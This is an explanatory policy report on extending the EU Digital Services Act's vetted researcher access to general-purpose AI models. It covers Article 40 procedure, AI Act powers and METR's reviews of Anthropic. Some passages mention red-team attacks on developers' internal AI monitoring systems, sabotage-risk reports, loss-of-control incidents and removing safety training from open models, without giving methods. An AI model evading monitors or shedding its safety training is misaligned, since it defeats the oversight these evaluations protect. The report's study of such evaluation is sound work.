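# Whether vetted researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act could be extended to general-purpose AI models

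## How Article 40 works and what a general-purpose AI model is

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give outside researchers data for studying risks to society. A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national authority. If the authority approves the project, the researcher becomes a "vetted researcher" for that project and the company must provide the data.

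The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act has no counterpart to Article 40 of the DSA, although the EU designated ChatGPT's search service under the DSA's strictest tier on 31 August 2026. Whether the EU could extend vetted access to the models themselves depends on the wording of both laws and on what a model is, technically.

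### The two routes to data

The DSA puts its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Researchers can use Article 40 only against these designated services, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) points out that before the DSA, researchers relied on the companies' goodwill or on personal contacts, which favoured Americans with ties to the industry.

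Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny* reprints Article 40 in full. Under the article's opening paragraphs, regulators can demand data to check compliance and can require platforms to explain how their algorithms are designed and tested. Paragraphs 4 and 12 give researchers two separate ways to get data.

Article 40(12) covers data that is already publicly accessible in the service's online interface, such as public posts and comments. Platforms must provide it without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Academics and people from non-profit bodies qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and request only what the research needs. Platforms check these conditions themselves, and their practices vary considerably. Seiling and colleagues counted 8 questions on Snap's application form and 55 on Meta's. Some applicants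 said they were rejected because they lived outside the EU, which is not a ground for rejection in Article 40.

Article 40(4) is the broader route and the one people usually mean by vetted access. It gives researchers access to non-public data, such as the history of what a platform recommended to particular users, or internal documents on how the company made a decision. The Digital Services Coordinator, the public authority that supervises the DSA in each member state, vets the researchers. The research may only help detect, identify and understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess the measures platforms take against those risks. Researchers do not have to live in the EU.

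### A request for non-public data, step by step

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* sets out the detailed procedure. The European Commission adopted it on 1 July 2025, and it entered into force on 29 October. It applies only to access under Article 40(4) and, as Hogan Lovells notes, does not cover public data under Article 40(12).

Before anyone applies, each platform has to publish a data catalogue describing the data it holds and how that data is structured. It also has to suggest suitable "access modalities", the technical, legal and organisational conditions for handing data over. The catalogue is there because platforms expect researchers to ask for specific data, but researchers cannot know what a company collects internally. The catalogue need not be exhaustive, and applicants may ask for data that is not in it.

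The researcher then applies through an online portal that the Commission hosts. The application can go to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU establishment, or to the coordinator in the country of the researcher's institution, who makes an initial assessment and passes the file on. The coordinator of establishment decides in either case, and for most designated platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU-based researchers to start with their home coordinator because the regulator expects a high volume of applications. The regulator accepts applications only in English or Irish.

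Article 40(8) sets seven conditions, and the applicant has to show that the project meets every one:

- (a) the researcher belongs to a research organisation, as the EU's 2019 copyright directive defines that term;
- (b) the researcher is independent of commercial interests;
- (c) the application discloses who funds the research;
- (d) the researcher can meet the security and confidentiality requirements of the request, can protect personal data, and describes the measures for doing so;
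- (e) the data and the time frame are necessary for the research and proportionate to it, and the expected results will serve the purposes of Article 40(4);
- (f) the researcher will carry out the planned work for those purposes;
- (g) the researcher promises to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable period.

The European Commission's rules set out how researchers can document that they meet these conditions. An employment contract can prove affiliation. A signed declaration is enough to show independence, and it covers only commercial interests relevant to the project, which is a milder test than the wording of (b) suggests. The funding statement must give the funder, the amount and the duration, and mention grant applications still under review. Researchers who ask for personal data also need a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.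 The legal basis is simpler for platforms, because Article 40(4) itself obliges them to share the data.

The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. It can take longer in justified cases if it tells the researcher why and sets a new date. Such cases might include a transfer of data outside the EU or a possible threat to the Union's security. The coordinator may consult independent experts, and it has to give reasons if it refuses. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with the start and end dates of access, a summary of the project and the access modalities, and it publishes an overview on the portal. The platform may have to transmit the data to the researchers, or let them work on it inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that the data does not leave. The list of possible modalities is open-ended, which is relevant to anyone drafting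 an extension to AI models.

A platform that objects has 15 days to ask for an amendment. Article 40(5) allows two grounds. Either the platform does not have access to the data, or giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, trade secrets above all. Under Article 40(6) the objection has to come with a proposal for another way of providing the data, or for other data that would be sufficient for the purpose. So the law leaves no room for a bare refusal. The coordinator rules within another 15 days. It looks at whether the platform has substantiated the problem, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the chosen modalities already reduce it. Recital 21 of the delegated regulation adds that commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal, though they may justify a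 change in the means of access, such as stricter confidentiality terms. (Recitals are the preamble of an EU law: they guide its interpretation and do not bind on their own.)

If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline. If the coordinator agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the request to appoint a mediator and begin mediation, which may then last at most 40 working days. The researcher may join if the coordinator invites them. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point.

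These limits add up to 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, a little under eight months, if the platform contests everything and nobody misses a deadline or goes to court. An uncontested request takes about half as long. Platform data mostly keeps its value over such a period, but a developer that replaces its models every few months could retire the model a researcher applied to study before the process ends.

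When it provides the data, the platform must tell the coordinator within three working days that access has begun, and must supply the documentation needed to use the data, such as codebooks, changelogs and descriptions of the system's architecture. It may not restrict the researchers' choice of standard analytical tools or impose its own storage and deletion rules, unless the reasoned request provides for this. The coordinator can end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions of Article 40(8), but must hear the researcher first. Researchers must publish their results free of charge, with due regard to the privacy of the platform's users.

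### What the researcher can ask for

Article 40 speaks of "data" throughout, and the delegated regulation, which has a whole article of definitions, does not define the word. Recital 13 gives examples instead:

- data about users, such as profile information, networks of relationships, and individual histories of what a person saw and engaged with;
- interactions, such as comments;
- data about content recommendations, including the data that a platform uses to personalise them;
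- data about the targeting of advertisements and about profiling, including prices such as the cost per click;
- results from tests of new features before release, including A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions to different groups of users;
- data about content moderation and governance, including algorithmic moderation systems, changelogs and archives of moderated material;
- prices, quantities and characteristics of goods or services that people sell through the platform.

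The European Commission calls these "current examples" and expects that the list may evolve. Nearly all are records of something that happened on a service. The entries on feature tests and moderation systems come closest to covering the systems themselves, but even there the recital refers to data *on* the systems. Permission to operate a system or experiment on it would be new.

### Models and the products built on them

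In the version reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. Since "significant generality" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *General FAQ* offers a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps on decimal numbers) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model can meet this test without counting as general-purpose, or count without meeting it. The definition leaves out models that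 a company uses for research, development or prototyping and has not yet put on the market, so a researcher-access clause that borrowed the definition unchanged would not cover a developer's unreleased models.

A model is a very large file of numbers, together with the code that runs it. ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI built around a model by adding a chat window, user accounts, stored conversations, standing instructions that the user does not see, safety filters and web search. The AI Act calls such a product a general-purpose AI system and regulates it separately from the model inside it. Different companies can build the same model into hundreds of products. The Act calls each company that builds a model into a system a "downstream provider", even when it made the model itself.

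The distinction matters because the DSA applies to services, while the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to models. It also affects what a study can show. Suppose a chatbot gives voters the wrong closing time for polling stations. The model may have learned a wrong time in training, the web search may have fetched an outdated page, or a standing instruction may have distorted a correct answer. A researcher often cannot tell which of these happened from the chat window.

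### What happens to one prompt

When a user enters the prompt "Polling stations close at", the software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies other simple operations and sends the output to the next layer.

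A model processes text by multiplying numbers that represent the text by other numbers, called weights. A large model has billions of weights, which are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types. They contain everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

The intermediate results are called activations. They depend on the prompt, so changing it to "Supermarkets close at" changes the activations but not the weights. Researchers who can read them can look for traces of how the model arrives at an answer, such as whether the activations encode that the question concerns an election.

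The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into output probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z_i*, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)).

Suppose only three continuations are possible, "8", "7" and "9", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. (The figures are invented, and a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens.) The formula converts these scores into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then picks one token, commonly at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next token. A user who sees "8" has no reason to doubt it, but a researcher who can see the probabilities knows that about one user in three would get a different hour. Someone with only the chat window could also find this out by asking the same question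 several hundred times.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A researcher might supply a few hundred questions about polling hours with the correct answers. For each example, the training software measures the model's error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. If "7" is right, the error is 1.41 at a probability of 24% and would fall to 0.11 at 90%. The software then computes gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next example. A developer can offer fine-tuning as a service, which lets the researcher question the altered model without receiving its weights.

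Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which institutions fine-tuned openly available models with fairly small data sets and quickly and materially changed their capabilities. They used far less than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modified model counts as a new one, with its own provider, when the modification reaches that one-third threshold. Few modifications are likely to reach it at present, and an academic project almost certainly would not, so a vetted researcher could fine-tune a model without becoming its provider in law.

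### The threshold for the most capable models

The AI Act subjects some general-purpose models to additional duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Article 51, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in under twelve days. The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

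The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and national governments had urged it to. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without reopening the law. Doing so would also change which models were covered by a researcher-access clause tied to "models with systemic risk".

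### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but they mean different things by it. The DSA gives no general definition. Article 34(1) lists the kinds of harm that the largest services have to assess: the spread of illegal content; negative effects on fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination; negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. These risks may come from a service's design or from how people use it. Seiling and colleagues read the list as a minimum that research can add to. On that reading, each application for data helps settle what the term covers, which makes the term flexible but also lets platforms dispute its scope.

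The AI Act does define systemic risk, in Article 3(65), as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into everything built on it. The European Commission describes these as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and includes loss of control over a model among them in its guidance for providers.

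The DSA's and the AI Act's lists of systemic risks overlap on health, public security and fundamental rights, but the DSA ties these risks to services with very many users, while the AI Act ties them to what a model can do. A modest model in a chatbot with 60 million European users could mislead voters about polling hours and pose a systemic risk under the DSA only. A far more capable model with a few thousand business customers could pose a systemic risk under the AI Act if it could help someone design a pathogen, but the DSA's duties would not apply because the model is not part of a service with enough users. Article 40(4) allows access only for research on the risks in the DSA's list. If the same wording were applied to AI models, it would be unclear whether much of AI safety research, including work on loss of control, qualified for access.

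### The question in parts

Extending Article 40 to general-purpose models would require five choices. The first is what researchers can access. The term "data" fits conversation records well enough, but it would have to be decided whether researchers should also get output probabilities, activations, fine-tuning or the weights. The second is how they get access, which depends on the first, because running experiments on a model requires a different secure environment from reading a table of user histories. The third is who can apply and for what research. Condition (a) of Article 40(8) excludes anyone not affiliated with a research organisation, and the purpose clause excludes research on risks that the DSA does not list. The fourth is who decides on applications, which could still be the national coordinator or could be the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose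 models. The fifth is the legal basis. Article 40 binds a company only as the provider of a very large platform or search engine, and most developers of AI models do not run one, so the extension would need a basis in the DSA, the AI Act or a new instrument.

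## What access developers already give without a mandate

A legal right of access is worth drafting only if researchers cannot get what they need without one. Developers of closed models, whose weights are kept private, let anyone with an account query the models. Some give researchers free credits, and a few invited organisations also see internal evidence. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it without asking permission.

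### What researchers could get in 2024

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) covers six developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Harrington and Vermeulen, who work at the consultancy AWO, read the companies' policies and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024, and updated their account of the companies that August. The Mozilla Foundation supported the study. It left out Meta because anyone could download the weights of its Llama 2. The findings describe access terms in 2024, for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

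Most outside researchers relied on the developers' paid APIs, which let a program send prompts and collect the answers automatically. The cost adds up because rare failures take many prompts to find. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95). A study with 200 questions would need 600,000 answers and cost $6,000 at an assumed price of one cent each. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers offered $1,000 in credits.

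That programme was for work on safety and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). It did not allow fine-tuning or exempt researchers from the usage policy. OpenAI's programme covered more subjects, including fairness and societal impact, but the company took four to six weeks to review applications and did not reply to rejected applicants. Companies also donated credits to the National AI Research Resource, an American public pilot that allocates computing power to researchers. OpenAI earmarked up to $1 million there for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Anthropic supported ten researchers on climate-related projects and excluded research on its own model, Claude.

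Developers chose who got access to their models before release. OpenAI let 50 outside researchers test GPT-4 early and acknowledged a bias towards English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and the UK. It later recruited through an open call. Anthropic and Inflection brought in biosecurity specialists, in line with their own risk priorities, although Anthropic also worked with outside groups on child safety, elections and radicalisation. Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that choosing the researchers lets developers favour research that suits them or threatens them less commercially. Their evidence is stronger that developers could do this than that they did, because outsiders could not check how researchers were selected.

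Even a government had trouble getting voluntary access. In 2023, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta voluntarily agreed to let the UK government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released new models without giving it access, though Google and Anthropic later allowed some tests. Developers reportedly worried about setting a precedent for other countries. They also complained that the institute had not explained how it would test the models or how long that would take.

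Researchers could not always be sure what they were testing. Google offered stable versions of Gemini and announced when it would retire them, but most developers were less clear about versions, and they could quickly change the filters around a model. The image generators DALL-E and Gemini, for instance, had a filter that added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse, so anyone measuring the diversity of the pictures was measuring the filter along with the model.

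The survey found that none of the developers shared any information about usage trends. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published aggregate studies of how people use their chatbots, but the companies set the terms of those studies and chose the categories.

### Suspended accounts and the safe-harbour proposal

Researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour have to provoke it, and a developer's monitoring system cannot easily distinguish them from attackers. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that four of the six developers had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Suspensions seem to have been rare. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly closed the accounts of researchers testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and gave no refund.

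The table sets out what Harrington and Vermeulen recorded in 2024.

| Developer | Credits or grants for researchers | Suspended researchers' accounts | Legal protection for good-faith security research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the researcher follows its policy |
| Anthropic | Yes, $1,000 | Yes | Partial: Anthropic decides what counts as good faith |
| Google | No | Unclear | No explicit protection |
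| Cohere | Yes | Unclear | No explicit protection |
| Midjourney | No, and it banned automated use | Yes | No explicit protection |
| Inflection | Unclear: the survey's text and annex disagree | Yes | No explicit protection |

The last column covers security research, such as breaking into a system or extracting its training data. Harrington and Vermeulen could not establish that any of the six gave the same protection to safety research, such as getting a model to produce instructions for a weapon.

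The legal risk to researchers comes mainly from laws against hacking. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue over it. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise attacks on information systems, but only suggests that they provide legal ways to report security gaps. Someone who only types prompts into an account they are entitled to use has arguably done no more than breach the terms of service. Courts have not settled this question for AI models, and the uncertainty may deter researchers.

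Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" with a legal and a technical part. Under the legal part, developers would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and responsibly report what they find. To deal with account suspensions, the technical part would have researchers register their identity and research plan in advance. If the monitoring system flagged an account, the developer would check its activity against the plan. Independent reviewers would hear appeals, and the developer would commit to restoring the accounts of good-faith researchers. In another version, several outside organisations would give out access within their own networks and take responsibility for misuse.

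A company's promise does not bind a public prosecutor, so Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that EU member states could also publish policies on not prosecuting such research. Vetting under Article 40 already produces most of what the technical part needs: a named researcher, a project summary, and start and end dates. A developer could check a flagged account against that approval. But the protection would have to cover ordinary accounts as well as any special research connection. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might offer researchers a slightly different model from the public one, and recommend testing deployed models through the commercial API or public interface.

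### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2024 outside researchers generally could not get internal documents on how a company designed and developed its models, but a few invited evaluators now can. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written-out reasoning, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published report.

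Anthropic has given METR deeper access over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. In March 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

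An invited reviewer can also be critical. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that automating AI research posed little risk, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

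In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the results of one long engagement.

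*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's study of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the increase was due to AI doing part of the research. A team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers measure model use), which were used mostly for data analysis.

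METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks performance on tasks with checkable answers. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence on this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

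Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

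Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. It could decline requests for information. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is harder to correct for than a redaction, because METR never had a result to withhold or describe.

Still, METR's access gave the public information that Anthropic had not. Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR read the private version, which had a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading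 indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The terms of such reviews vary even within one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review, which covered a separate part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. The reviewers had agreed to these terms before the October announcement and expected different ones in future. Under Article 40, the grounds for objecting are the same for every platform, and the coordinator rules on objections.

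### What employees can tell an evaluator

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

Outside reviews depend heavily on staff who explain what the data mean and point out what is missing. A company may have good reason to punish leaks, and an evaluator's right to information does not give every employee a right to share it. But if employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, they will probably say less. Article 40 avoids some of this difficulty because the regulator's reasoned request specifies the access to be given, but it does not protect an employee who volunteers more.

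### Open-weight models as a substitute

A researcher who holds the weights can read a model's activations, compute gradients, fine-tune it and undo parts of its safety training. The developer cannot suspend the researcher's account or change the model halfway through a study. This access may be all a researcher needs to study how language models store facts or to test whether a new auditing method works. It is also more than the six closed developers offered in 2024. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, requires inspecting and modifying the model.

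Open training data can be just as useful. Audits of LAION-5B, a public dataset that some developers used for training, found racist content and child sexual abuse material. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can still keep its training data secret.

Some results from open models carry over to closed models better than others. If researchers find a way to strip an open model of its safety training, they have good reason to try the same method on a closed one. But if they look for a dangerous ability in an open model and do not find it, they have learned little about a stronger model, which may well have it. Testing several sizes of the same open model can reveal a trend, but extending it to another company's model assumes similar data and training methods, and closed developers seldom disclose enough to check this.

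Using figures from Anthropic, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Either way, an industry average would have been a poor guide to Anthropic.

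Many questions about risk also concern one particular product. If an open model gives the wrong closing time for polling stations, that doesn't show that ChatGPT would do the same, because ChatGPT may have different training data, standing instructions and web search. Studying an open model could not have revealed that DALL-E was rewriting its users' prompts. Only OpenAI has the records of what people ask ChatGPT and how often its safety filters fail. Open models are therefore a fair substitute in research on methods and mechanisms, but a weak one for holding a particular company to account.

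### Should developers choose their examiners?

Voluntary access can be quick. METR published its assessment twelve weeks after starting work at Anthropic, although the parties must have needed some time to agree terms first. Under Article 40, a coordinator has 80 working days, or sixteen weeks, just to decide on an application. Invited evaluators can also investigate more thoroughly. METR interviewed staff, read a confidential risk report and could follow up on what it found. A vetted researcher requests specified data and has no right to interview anyone.

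Developers also have a reasonable concern about whom they let in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company prefers to show the information to evaluators who have the necessary expertise and no equity in the company, and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Security is hard even for specialist evaluators such as METR. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. A university department with access to unreleased models would also be a target.

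The problem with voluntary access is that the company being examined chooses the examiner and can end the arrangement. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. During the Anthropic assessment, one team member received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no conflict of interest review that person's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors act for a public authority and the bank cannot send them away.

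The May and November reviews both publicly contradicted Anthropic, so Gyges's conclusion goes too far if it means that METR only tells the company what it wants to hear. The worry about authority is better founded, and METR shares part of it. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest evaluator in that position may have to consider, with each criticism, whether it will be invited back.

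Another objection is scientific and would apply even to a completely independent evaluator. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that research on losing control of AI is too immature for evaluators simply to verify a company's claims. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Other researchers need to see the evidence itself, not only one team's conclusion about it, to find mistakes and propose better tests.

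A mandate modelled on Article 40 would only partly meet this objection. A second team could apply to see the same evidence, and if the company refused, a regulator would decide. But Article 40 protects trade secrets, and it requires researchers to publish their results but not the data. Much of what Anthropic redacted might therefore stay out of public view even under a mandate.

The case for mandating access is strongest where a developer has little reason to offer it. Companies have been fairly willing to let outsiders study risks that they worry about themselves, such as biological weapons and AI agents that might sabotage their work. Midjourney, however, had an obvious commercial reason not to help people show that its product copied protected images. Harrington and Vermeulen favour an independent body to allocate access, with a legal mandate if developers will not cooperate. Such a mandate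 could reduce voluntary access, because a developer that now gives METR free access to its offices might decide to provide only the legal minimum.

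## What the AI Act gives regulators and does not give researchers

The AI Act lets the European Commission, rather than the developer, choose who examines a general-purpose AI model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents about a model, test it and restrict its access to the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, the powers start in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

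A university researcher cannot start any of these procedures, and the Act rarely entitles her to see what comes out of them. The European Commission's online edition of the Act gives the wording of *Article 53*, *Article 90*, *Article 91* and *Article 92*. The table compares them with Articles 55 and 68. (The AI Board, which appears in the last row, represents the member states.)

| Provision | Subject | Who may see the material | Who can start the process | What the Act makes public |
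|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Documentation of every general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities, on request; companies building on the model get a separate set | The developer prepares it; the authorities ask for it | A summary of the training content |
| Article 55 | Evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports for models with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents | The developer | Nothing |
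| Articles 68 and 90 | Expert advice and alerts | The scientific panel and the AI Office | The panel | No duty to publish alerts |
| Article 91 | Demands for documents and information | The Commission, and the panel where its tasks require it | The Commission, sometimes at the panel's request | No duty to publish |
| Article 92 | Evaluation of the model itself | AI Office staff and experts whom the Commission appoints | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | No duty to publish |

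### What developers must write down

Article 53 requires the developer to keep up-to-date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The developer hands this over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Companies that want to build the model into their own products receive other documents, which must explain what the model can and cannot do, though the developer may protect its trade secrets in them. Researchers get only the training summary, which follows an AI Office template.

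Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. A researcher-access clause could use this list for part of what the DSA's data catalogues do, since researchers could request documents that every covered developer must have. This would leave out some open models. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use does not have to draw up this documentation, unless the model has systemic risk.

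Article 55 applies only to models that the AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The developer carries out these evaluations itself. Recital 114 mentions "independent external testing" as one possibility, so a company could probably comply with the wording of the Act without letting an outsider test anything.

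### The scientific panel

The scientific panel is the part of the Act that most resembles a body of vetted researchers. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 experts, mostly academics, whom the Commission appointed for renewable 24-month terms. Article 68, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires them to have AI expertise and be independent of every AI provider.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's test for systemic risk. Article 90 requires the panel to set out the facts and its reasons, and lets it rely on information it gathered on its own initiative. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if the panel needs it for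 its tasks.

An outside researcher who found that a public chatbot gave usable instructions for making a pathogen could informally take her evidence to a member of the AI Act's scientific panel, but nobody would be obliged to answer her. A company that builds on a model has a formal right under Article 89 to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. A researcher has only the general right to complain to a national market surveillance authority, and those authorities do not supervise general-purpose models.

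Panel members also have no right under the Act to run their own studies on a developer's model and publish the results. Their role is to advise the AI Office, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on how well people can still monitor models, and on AI that improves itself. Many academics would want to study these subjects but have no comparable access to the evidence.

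### Demanding information and testing the model

Article 91 allows the Commission to ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. If this information is not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without first finding the documents insufficient. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can require access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

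These grounds do not cover every harm a model can cause. If a model without systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, misled voters about polling hours, the AI Office could evaluate it only to check whether the developer had met its legal duties. For such a model, those duties mostly concern documentation and copyright.

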